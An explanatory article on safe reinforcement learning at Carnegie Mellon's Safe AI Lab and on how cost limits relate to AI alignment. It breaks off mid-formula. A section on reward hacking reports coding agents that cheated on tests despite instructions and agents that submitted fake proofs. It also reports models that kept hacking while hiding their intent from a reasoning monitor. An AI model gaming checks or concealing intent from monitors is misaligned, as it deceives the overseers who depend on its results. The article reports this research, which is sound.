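# The CMU Safe AI Lab's safe reinforcement learning and the AI alignment debate

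## What does the CMU Safe AI Lab mean by safe reinforcement learning?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Engineers want it for machines that can injure people or break things, such as self-driving cars and robot arms. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its users or designers intend. Researchers in both fields say they are working on safe AI, but work on safe reinforcement learning usually starts with definitions of progress and harm already written down. Alignment researchers ask whether those definitions match what people want, and whether the trained system has learned to pursue them.

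Ding Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), directs the university's Safe AI Lab. Zhao wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan on testing automated vehicles, and vehicles have stayed near the center of the lab's work. The CMU Robotics Institute names autonomy and healthcare as the lab's main applications and lists Ford, Uber, Bosch and Rolls-Royce among its industrial partners. The lab's website gives its mission as "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale" and divides its research into four areas: systems that cope with unfamiliar environments, generative AI for building simulations where real data are scarce, applications in transportation and healthcare, and AI safety. The site explains AI safety in one line, "Make decisions with critical constraints."

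### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes decisions) acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Zhao co-wrote, describes this setting as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. For a self-driving car, the state is the car's position and speed together with the traffic around it, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function might give the car a positive reward for every meter of progress toward its destination. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. During training, the agent makes many trips, or episodes, and its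 policy is shifted toward behavior that has earned more total reward.

Nothing in that procedure keeps the car off the sidewalk unless the reward happens to penalize driving there. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds a second signal. At every step the agent now receives a cost as well as a reward. The cost is zero or positive, and it scores harm or rule-breaking. The designer also picks a cost limit, written κ. With π for the policy, *r* for reward and *c* for cost, the problem becomes:

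$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

The left-hand part gives the agent's objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The right-hand part rules out any policy whose expected total cost is above κ. Xu and colleagues do not apply a factor like γ to the cost sum, so a collision at the end of a trip counts as much as one at the start.

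Suppose, for example, that the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each second the car spends too close to another road user and a cost of 100 to a collision, and sets the limit κ at 1. The car may then arrive as quickly as it can, as long as its average cost per trip is no more than 1. There will often be faster policies that break this limit, which the lab calls tempting policies. If there were none, an engineer could drop the cost and train on reward alone.

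### What an average permits

The E in the formula stands for an expected value, an average over all the trips that the policy might produce. A car that completes 99 trips at no cost and has a 100-unit collision on the next one has an average cost of exactly 1, so it satisfies the constraint. Because costs are never negative, an average of 1 means that at most one trip in a hundred can cost 100 units or more, but the constraint doesn't limit the cost of any particular trip. The survey's wording is a little imprecise here, since its text refers to keeping "the episodic cost" under the threshold while its formula bounds only the expectation.

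The lab scores its experiments by the same convention. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded behavior. It divided each agent's total cost by κ and counted the agent as safe if the result was at most 1, so "safe" in a results table of this kind means that the agent stayed within its cost budget.

Xu and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the limit applies at every state the agent passes through:

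$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every step } t$$

When κ is zero, this forbids any step that incurs a cost, and a series of cost-free trips can no longer offset a bad one.

Another choice is when the limit applies. In what the survey calls safe deployment, only the finished policy has to respect the limit. The agent may crash any number of times while learning, which is tolerable in a simulator. Safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to respect the limit too, which matters for a robot that learns on a real factory floor. According to the survey, in many cases no precise description of the risk exists. Engineers then cannot prevent every failure by listing the dangers beforehand, and the agent has to learn some of them.

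Unless they state otherwise, Xu and colleagues assume safe deployment with a limit on the whole episode. Both assumptions are weaker than the alternatives, and they explain that the stricter formulations are harder and less studied.

Others consider the average too weak a measure of safety. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation at a National Science Foundation workshop, that an expectation gives too little information for safe decisions. They propose estimating the whole distribution of outcomes, so that a designer can see how likely the worst ones are. Another Carnegie Mellon group, the Intelligent Control Lab, works on hard limits instead. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the lab's Weiye Zhao (not Ding Zhao), He and colleagues (2025) grant that existing agents can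 be safe "in expectation" but call meeting a hard constraint at every time step a formidable challenge.

Guarantees of this kind are difficult partly because they need knowledge that the agent may not have. One approach adds a safety layer, a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. According to Xu and colleagues, such layers have reached zero violations in some environments, but only where the program can predict the next state precisely, which restricts them to fairly simple dynamics. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, found that improving an agent's safety can also undermine it, because a safer policy produces fewer violations and so gives the agent fewer examples from which to learn which states are dangerous. They prove that the error bound on the agent's estimate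 of which states are safe grows as the share of violations in its data shrinks.

### A price on harm

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The price, written λ, is the amount of reward the agent loses for each unit of cost. The method combines the two signals into one score:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \text{expected reward} + \lambda\,(\kappa - \text{expected cost})$$

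Training then alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, the agent improves its policy by any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, treating *L* as the thing to maximize. Next the algorithm measures the average cost of the new policy and adjusts the price in proportion to the overshoot, never letting it drop below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - \kappa)\big)$$

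Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is under it.

Suppose tailgating gains the car 10 units of reward and adds 4 units of cost. If the penalty is 2 per unit of cost, the car loses 8 and still gains 2 overall, so it tailgates. If the penalty is 3, it would lose 12, so it keeps its distance. If its average cost then falls below the limit κ, the penalty gradually decreases until some tailgating is worthwhile again. An agent that can earn more reward by adding cost will usually end up close to the limit, because staying further below it means giving up reward. A designer who sets κ at 1 should therefore expect an average cost of about 1.

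Early researchers chose λ by hand, but Xu and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the choice and often poor. When λ is adjusted automatically, the designer instead states a tolerable amount of harm, which is easier to discuss with a regulator or a customer than how many meters of progress are worth one near miss. According to the survey, the penalized problem and the original constrained problem have the same optimal value under mild assumptions.

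In practice, the penalty set by the Lagrange multiplier adjusts only after the cost has changed, so the policy overshoots the limit, the penalty grows too large, the policy becomes too cautious, and the cycle repeats. One group reduced these swings with the type of controller used for cruise control, which responds to how fast an error is changing as well as to its size. But *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still lists delayed correction of violations as a common fault of these methods. It also still describes the CMDP as the typical model of the field. The safe-learning chapter of a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers CMDPs and the Lagrangian method before discussing when engineers should not use constrained learning at all.

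Zhao's group has worked on several of these weak points. One of its methods, CVPO, replaces the back-and-forth adjustment of λ with a convex optimization problem, a type that computers solve reliably, and then fits the policy to the solution. Another method trains a single policy that can adapt to a new cost limit without retraining, so a user can lower κ on a wet day. Yao, a doctoral student in the lab, lists it among the group's 2023 papers. Both methods still require someone to decide what the cost function counts.

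### Preferences as a given

In their 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues divide trustworthiness into intrinsic and extrinsic matters. The intrinsic ones are robustness, safety and generalization. A robust car copes with a dirty camera or a weak brake, a safe one keeps its costs under the limit, and one that generalizes can drive in a city or a season absent from its training. The extrinsic matters mainly involve people: human feedback, ethics, fairness, privacy, and whether users trust the machine and can understand its decisions. Xu and colleagues discuss these only in their outlook on future research, and before that they assume that "the human preference and setting of the agent and environment are pre-defined."

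This assumption is reasonable for an engineering survey. It may even be roughly true for a car, since traffic law and common sense already settle much of what a driver should avoid. It also makes the theorems possible, because nobody can prove that a policy respects a constraint until the constraint has been defined. But it requires the whole question of what people want to be settled before the mathematics begins, and much of the disagreement between this field and alignment research is about whether that can be done.

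The survey treats that question as difficult. Its outlook discusses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use a person's behavior to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. These methods assume that people act nearly optimally, but the survey says that people frequently do not. They misjudge risks or act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and a learner that takes their behavior at face value will infer the wrong preferences. The survey considers agents that understand human preferences part of an open problem, and it warns that safety constraints themselves are usually hard to characterize.

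The lab's research has changed considerably since 2022. Yao's listed papers move from constrained reinforcement learning in 2023 and 2024 to the reasoning of large language models in 2025. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper co-written by Zhao, presents a way to prepare language models so that reinforcement learning improves their reasoning more efficiently. The lab also continues to work on driving and robotics. Lin, another doctoral student, lists 2025 papers on traffic simulation and on adapting driving policies, and *Human2LocoMan*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, uses recordings of people to teach a four-legged robot to handle objects.

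Two of the newer papers come closer to the question that the survey set aside. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*, train language models to reason explicitly about safety before they answer. They argue that fixed refusals may stop a direct attack but work badly when the right answer depends on context. It is much less obvious how to measure whether a reply to a worried patient was harmful than how to measure the gap between two cars, and the paper does not fall back on a ready-made cost limit. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), which Yao co-wrote, is about assistants that should finish a task without pestering the user. Adjusting a single weight between those two aims failed to improve both, so the researchers set the weight to zero and trained for better habits of gathering information and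 planning. Neither paper addresses alignment in its broadest sense, but in both the hard part is working out what good behavior is.

### The alignment researchers' worry

CoRe Safe AI, a separate Carnegie Mellon center, describes two strands of early work on AI safety. One dealt with the systems of the day, for instance by keeping early self-driving cars from crashing. The other was theoretical and tried to anticipate systems that did not yet exist. Zhao's lab grew out of the first kind of work, and many of the alignment field's concerns come from the second. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) raises a demanding version of these concerns when he asks how to shape an advanced AI's motivations well enough that it does not go rogue, even in situations where going rogue would succeed.

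Less dramatic versions of the worry apply to a delivery robot. Alignment researchers call the formal statement of what a system should do and avoid its specification, which can differ from what people meant. In a CMDP, the specification is the reward, the cost and κ, and any of the three can be wrong. An agent may score well in a way its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking, or the cost function may leave out a harm that nobody thought to list. For example, a car whose cost function counts collisions but not cyclists forced off the road can stay under its limit on every trip while still forcing cyclists off the road. Even with a faultless specification, training may produce a system that behaves well in every test but has learned some other goal.

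## Does a cost limit solve the problem of specifying what people want?

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), a paper by OpenAI researchers, contains both a detailed case for safety constraints and the main objection to that case. It proposes making constrained reinforcement learning the standard way to build safety requirements into agents that learn by trial and error. The researchers released it with Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments with a reward function for the task and separate cost functions for safety.

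### Separating the dos from the don'ts

The proposal borrows from ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards (circumstances that lead to harm) and design the system to avoid them. Without constraints, the designer of a learning agent has to turn each hazard into a penalty and decide how much weight to give it against progress on the task.

Ray and colleagues saw two problems with using a fixed penalty weight. First, the designer can't tell from the weight, before training, how safe the resulting agent will be. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight ignores harm done during training, even when the finished policy is safe. A constraint deals with the first problem because the designer states the tolerable harm directly. The second is harder, and they acknowledge that the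 CMDP framework does not by itself explain how to keep an agent within its limit while it explores.

They also conjectured that "don'ts" would be more reusable than "dos". A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. They further conjectured that agents would learn safety requirements more easily if designers specified them separately.

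Ray and colleagues reported a more basic complaint from critics. Designers already make mistakes when they write reward functions, and constrained learning requires them to write cost functions too, where a mistake can also produce an unsafe agent. On this view, constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around" instead of solving it.

Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with the methods alignment researchers were already developing. If a program can learn a reward function from human judgments, it can learn a cost function the same way, so nobody has to write every prohibition by hand.

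The reply is correct, but it makes the significant concession that a constraint can represent human preferences only after another method has specified them. Safety Gym could not test how well that would work, because its environments came with their cost functions already written. How much an error in the cost function matters depends on how an agent behaves when the function is slightly wrong, and the CMU lab's own theory helps explain that.

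### Why agents use the whole allowance

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Zhao's lab, formally defines three kinds of policy. $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy π, and $V_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. In this paper, later rewards and costs both count for less than earlier ones. A feasible policy stays within the cost limit κ, meaning $V_c(\pi) \le \kappa$. An optimal policy, written π\*, has the highest expected total reward of any feasible policy. A tempting policy has a higher expected total reward than π\*, meaning $V_r(\pi) > V_r(\pi^*)$.

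In one simulated task, a robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost above a certain speed, so a tempting policy breaks the speed limit. In another, the robot earns reward for running around a circle that extends beyond the safe area, so a tempting policy leaves that area.

The paper's first lemma is that every tempting policy breaks the cost limit. This is because a tempting policy earns more reward than π\*, which by definition earns the most reward of any policy within the limit.

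The second lemma is that when tempting policies exist, an optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. To prove it, Liu and colleagues allow the agent to choose at random, at the start of each episode, which of several policies to follow. Suppose π\* cost less than κ. The agent could then follow some tempting policy π′ in a fraction α of its episodes and π\* in the rest, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c(\pi^*)}{V_c(\pi') - V_c(\pi^*)}$$

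This fraction raises the average cost to exactly κ, so the mixture is still feasible. The mixture also has a higher average reward than π\*, because some of its episodes follow a policy with higher reward. Therefore π\* was not optimal. Liu and colleagues add that the enlarged set of policies is often unnecessary, since in most environments the agent can find an ordinary policy whose cost is exactly κ.

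Suppose a delivery robot can follow three policies. Policy A waits for people to pass, B squeezes by them, and C pushes through crowds. The cost limit κ is 10.

| Policy | Reward | True cost | Cost recorded by a faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 10 |

When the sensor works, the best single policy for the robot is B, which leaves half the allowance unused. If the robot can mix policies, the formula gives α = (10 − 5)/(40 − 5) = 1/7, so the robot follows C in one episode in seven and B in the others. This gives an average reward of 14.86 and an average cost of exactly 10, although each episode spent on C still costs 40.

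The same numbers illustrate the complaint about penalty weights. If the designer drops the limit and subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the robot always chooses C when the penalty is below about 0.17, B when it is between 0.17 and 0.8, and A when it is higher. As the penalty rises, the average cost drops from 40 to 5 to 0, so a designer who wanted an average of 10 would have trouble finding a weight that produced it.

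If the sensor registers only a quarter of the harm that C does, perhaps because light collisions in a crowd don't trip it, C's recorded cost is 10, so C is permitted. C also has the highest reward, so the robot follows it in every episode, at a true cost of 40. If the sensor caught half of C's harm, the robot would follow C in one episode in three, and the true average cost would fall to about 16.7.

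The cost limit therefore blocks only the harmful shortcuts that the sensor detects. Optimization favors a harmful shortcut with a low recorded cost, because the robot can use it to earn more reward while staying within the limit. The operator may not notice, because the recorded average is 10 both when the sensor works and when it misses three-quarters of C's harm. The only visible change is that the robot has become more productive.

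Liu and colleagues make a related point in discussing attacks on an agent's observations. Engineers usually set a minimum for task performance but no maximum, so they notice when a car arrives late but may not when it arrives early. Safety signals can also be sparse, with no sign of a problem until a collision.

### Reward hacking in current systems

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way nobody intended. A coding agent does this when it writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The tests then play the same role as the robot's faulty sensor, because they check a few outputs but not how the program produced them.

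The largest recent study described here is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), from Harvard Business School. It comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each programming problem included a visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent that passed every test had therefore almost certainly broken the rules.

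Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence only described what the check measured, and the rule against cheating still applied. Among single agents who saw the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not see it.

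When a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Better detection helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission, and that they also learn how to cheat from the record because it shows them code that passes.

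The habit of cheating carried over to some extent. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty shared record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

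Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how models rank may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

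In a less controlled case from Google DeepMind, agents working on mathematical proofs got fraudulent ones past an automatic checker, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for good techniques.

None of these agents was training under a cost limit, and the weights of Vaid's models stayed fixed. The experiments therefore show that capable models exploit a flawed check even when told not to, but not that constrained training fails.

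Research on training comes closer to the robot example. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning could detect reward hacking in coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, in effect putting a cost on visible intent, models under strong optimization kept hacking but stopped revealing their intent in their reasoning. Vaid also cites four studies from 2024 and 2025, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on production training, in which reward hacking on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

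### Learning the cost from people

The 2019 reply to the critics has since had a practical trial in language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. If *r* is the score, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ is

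$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two scores. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which applied the CMDP to this process. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. The language model was trained to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a threshold, with a Lagrange multiplier adjusting the penalty for harm during training. This is very nearly what Ray and colleagues had suggested, with both the objective and the constraint learned from human data.

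The learned cost model also has faults. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) traces one to the comparisons used to train it. When two replies are both harmless, the model still has to rank one as worse, which can push that reply's score into the unsafe range. Dai and colleagues also trained the model on labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, but the comparisons can outweigh them. Five replies to a prompt yield ten comparisons and only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of replies.

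Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words more than to meaning. One prompt asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock. The reply said that this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith, yet the Safe RLHF cost model gave it 0.80, an unsafe score. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They say that harmful replies can pass as safe by avoiding the trigger words. This is a problem for the hope that a learned "don't" would carry over to new tasks, because the model had partly learned to react to particular words, and that would carry over too.

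Their own method, CS-RLHF, trains the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels and replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the threshold. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the overshoot as small as the designer likes, but in practice they use a moderate penalty and don't calculate the size the theorem requires. The new cost model matched human safety judgments about 92% of the time, and human evaluators preferred the resulting language model to existing ones in roughly 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

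Those are real improvements, but the theorem applies only to the cost model's score. With the robot's faulty sensor, even a very large penalty of this kind would make no difference, because C's recorded cost never exceeds the limit. The 92% agreement was measured on a set of examples, but training can reward a language model for producing replies on which the cost model and people disagree. Pandit and colleagues also had to decide what the labels meant. They marked any content that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and left questions of intent to future work.

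Other researchers have tightened the constraint, applied it at a different stage, or changed where it comes from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test after training, which a model passes only if there is high confidence that its cost is within the limit. In trials with three small language models, the method produced models that were safe by that standard with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model writes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a CMDP in which each new word is an action, and takes the constraints from demonstrations, on the view that human language already reflects limits such as not inciting harm.

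In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the agent learns only from a person's choices between two options, without seeing a reward or a cost, and every policy it tries during training has to respect the limits. The theory guarantees that the agent eventually comes close to the best permitted policy, given a great many human judgments. Once the permitted error is small, halving it multiplies the number sufficient for the guarantee by about 256. Fewer may be enough in practice, but human judgments are expensive to collect, and the guarantee assumes that people's answers reflect the harms that matter.

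### The lab's own language models

For language models, Zhao's group has used a different method, without a cost limit. In their paper on moving beyond fixed refusals, discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model on written examples of reasoning about safety, each followed by a reply.

One of their examples shows why blocking harmful output did not satisfy them. A user describes a plan for suicide and asks for advice. A model with an earlier defense, called a circuit breaker, produces gibberish. Their model declines to give the advice, urges the user to seek help and points to crisis support. A cost function that counted only harmful content would have given the gibberish a perfect score.

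The researchers built the training set from requests that others had already sorted. Some were harmful requests in disguise, for instance with a false claim of expertise or a persuasive argument attached. Others were harmless but contained sensitive words. The researchers gave each request to an existing model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. If the request was harmful, they told the model to consider the intent and possible consequences and then clearly reject it. If it was harmless, they told the model to explain why it deserved an answer. The model wrote 3,465 refusals for the disguised requests alone.

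For several styles of disguise, the model gave no harmful answers to the 135 test requests. On a separate benchmark of requests that a model should handle with care, 2 of its 392 replies were unacceptable. It also withstood all 100 attacks of kinds absent from its training, including text optimized by computer to defeat refusals. This suggests it learned more than a set of familiar phrasings.

But the method assumes a definition of harm. During training, a request's category determined the verdict before the reasoning began. Zhang and colleagues say that they avoid relying on fixed harmful and harmless categories, but only the finished model works without a label. They chose Llama to write the reasoning because its developers had already aligned it with human values. The new model therefore learns to recognize and explain harm as the original categories and Llama's judgments define it. If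 the novelist's question about locks had been categorized as harmful, the model would have learned to give thoughtful reasons for refusing to answer it.

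## Do results on robustness, generalization and rare failures carry over to advanced AI?

An agent with a correct cost function can still be unsafe, because sensors drift, real streets differ from simulated ones, and some failures are too rare to turn up in training. Zhao's lab has studied all three problems, mostly with robots and vehicles. How much each method helps with more advanced systems depends on what it assumes about the disturbance, the new situation or the test.

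### Small errors in what the agent observes

In addition to their lemmas on tempting policies, Liu and colleagues measured how easily a well-trained safe policy fails. They used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and an ant) on the running and circle tasks described earlier. They trained policies from five random seeds with a Lagrangian method and tested each policy for 50 episodes per condition.

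They then placed an adversary, a program that falsifies observations, between the sensors and the policy. It could change each reading only slightly, and it left the robot's true position and speed alone. One adversary chose errors that would lead the policy to the costliest actions. Another chose errors that would lead it to the most rewarding ones, with these results:

| Task | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, disturbed | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, disturbed |
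|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.16 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In Car-Run, cost rose from almost nothing to 184 while reward rose by 11%, so an operator who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong. Both can rise because a policy acting on a falsified sensor behaves like a new policy, and if that new policy is a tempting one, it must break the cost limit.

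The loss of safety is not always hidden, though. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, reward fell sharply, and an operator would probably have noticed. Reward likely fell because the adversary picks each error by estimating future reward on the false assumption that all later observations will be accurate.

An older attack, designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, pushes the agent's actions as far as possible from its usual ones. The attack cut the reward but often failed to increase safety violations, because an agent that does its task badly may also stay away from danger.

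Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from one falsified observation:

$$\text{rise in expected cost} \le 2L\epsilon\, C_m\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here ε is the largest permitted error, and *L* measures how sharply the policy's actions change with what it observes. *C*ₘ is the highest cost of a single step, and *p*ₛ is the greatest chance that any action leads straight into a costly state. If *C*ₘ is 1, γ is 0.99 and *L* times ε is 0.05, the limit is about 10 units out of a possible 100. Nearly all of it comes from the second term in the brackets, which covers later steps, because one wrong action can lead the robot to further costs. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes has a smaller *L* and therefore a lower limit.

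The lab's remedy is to train the agent against the adversary, gradually enlarging the permitted error so that the agent can still learn the task. In Car-Run, this cut the cost under the reward-raising adversary to 0.04 or less, while reward without an adversary fell by about a tenth. Training on random noise did almost nothing, leaving the cost at 184. The loss of reward was much larger in Drone-Circle, where a policy trained against the cost-raising adversary earned 310 without an adversary, down from 707. That policy still incurred a cost of 11 under the reward-raising adversary.

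In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the worst error of a given size stays within it under every error of that size. This is useful for a speedometer, whose errors have a natural size, but changes to the wording of a language model request do not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Training against an adversary may still help with language models, but someone first has to decide which rewordings count as small.

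### New places and wrong goals

In their 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues sort tests of generalization by how the test environments relate to the training environments. In some tests, both come from the same distribution, as when a car is trained on some of a city's streets and tested on similar ones. In others, they come from different distributions, as when a policy moves from a simulator to a real road, or when a car trained on dry days, wet days and dry nights is tested on a wet night. In a third kind, the test distribution keeps changing, so the agent has to detect each change and adapt without forgetting what it has learned.

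Some remedies change the training environments. Domain randomization varies friction, lighting, camera position and similar conditions, in the hope that the real world will resemble one more variation. Curriculum methods adjust the difficulty to the agent's progress, and adversarial methods use an opponent to search for conditions in which the agent does badly. Other remedies teach the agent features that carry over to new environments, or train it to adapt to them quickly. Most of this work concerns physical changes. For test environments drawn from a different distribution than the training ones, Xu and colleagues list nine methods that deal with new dynamics, such as altered friction, and one that deals with a new reward function.

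Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the training signal was correct. For example, a car might learn to stop for crosswalk markings instead of for people. If every pedestrian in training uses a crosswalk, the car earns full reward. After training, it would brake smoothly at an empty crosswalk but keep driving toward someone crossing elsewhere.

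*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied environment design to this problem. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, but going to the corner nearly always earns the same reward.

Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can fail to separate the two goals. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the goals call for different behavior, and suppose training finds a policy only within ε of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, the policy may pursue the wrong goal. For example, if one maze in 1,000 has its cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that is accurate only to 0.01 could produce this mouse instead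 of a perfect one. If the cheese were always elsewhere, the same mouse might earn almost nothing.

The alternative is to train on regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. An adversary looks for mazes with high regret, and the agent practices on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best reward on any mix of mazes.

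In experiments, domain randomization trained mice to seek the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this problem with only 1% of such mazes, and some with less. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than domain randomization because it estimated regret badly. The adversary also could not amplify a kind of maze that it could not find or create.

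This work overlaps directly with the lab's field. One of the methods tested was an improved form of prioritized level replay, and the survey by Xu and colleagues lists the original as a technique for generalization. But the method works only if the designers can build the revealing situations and the reward is reliable in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and concede that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases. They also cite a warning from Ngo and colleagues that making an agent more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could worsen the outcome, which would mean that some progress in robustness is not progress in alignment.

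### Counting failures that almost never happen

Good systems are hard to test because they rarely fail. If a car has a probability *p* of failing in each mile, independently of the others, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* miles without a failure. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, put the US rate in 2013 at one fatal crash per 99 million miles. To rule out a worse rate with 95% confidence, a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. In slides for a talk, Zhao (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 11 billion miles to prove that an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers.

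Plain simulation is cheaper per mile but has the same problem. After *n* runs, the standard error of the estimated failure rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a failure of one in a million, getting this down to 10% takes about 100 million runs.

Accelerated evaluation makes the dangerous cases more common and then corrects for having done so. If *f* is the real probability density of a situation *x* and *f*\* is its density in the altered simulator, each failure counts with a weight of *f*(*x*)/*f*\*(*x*):

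$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

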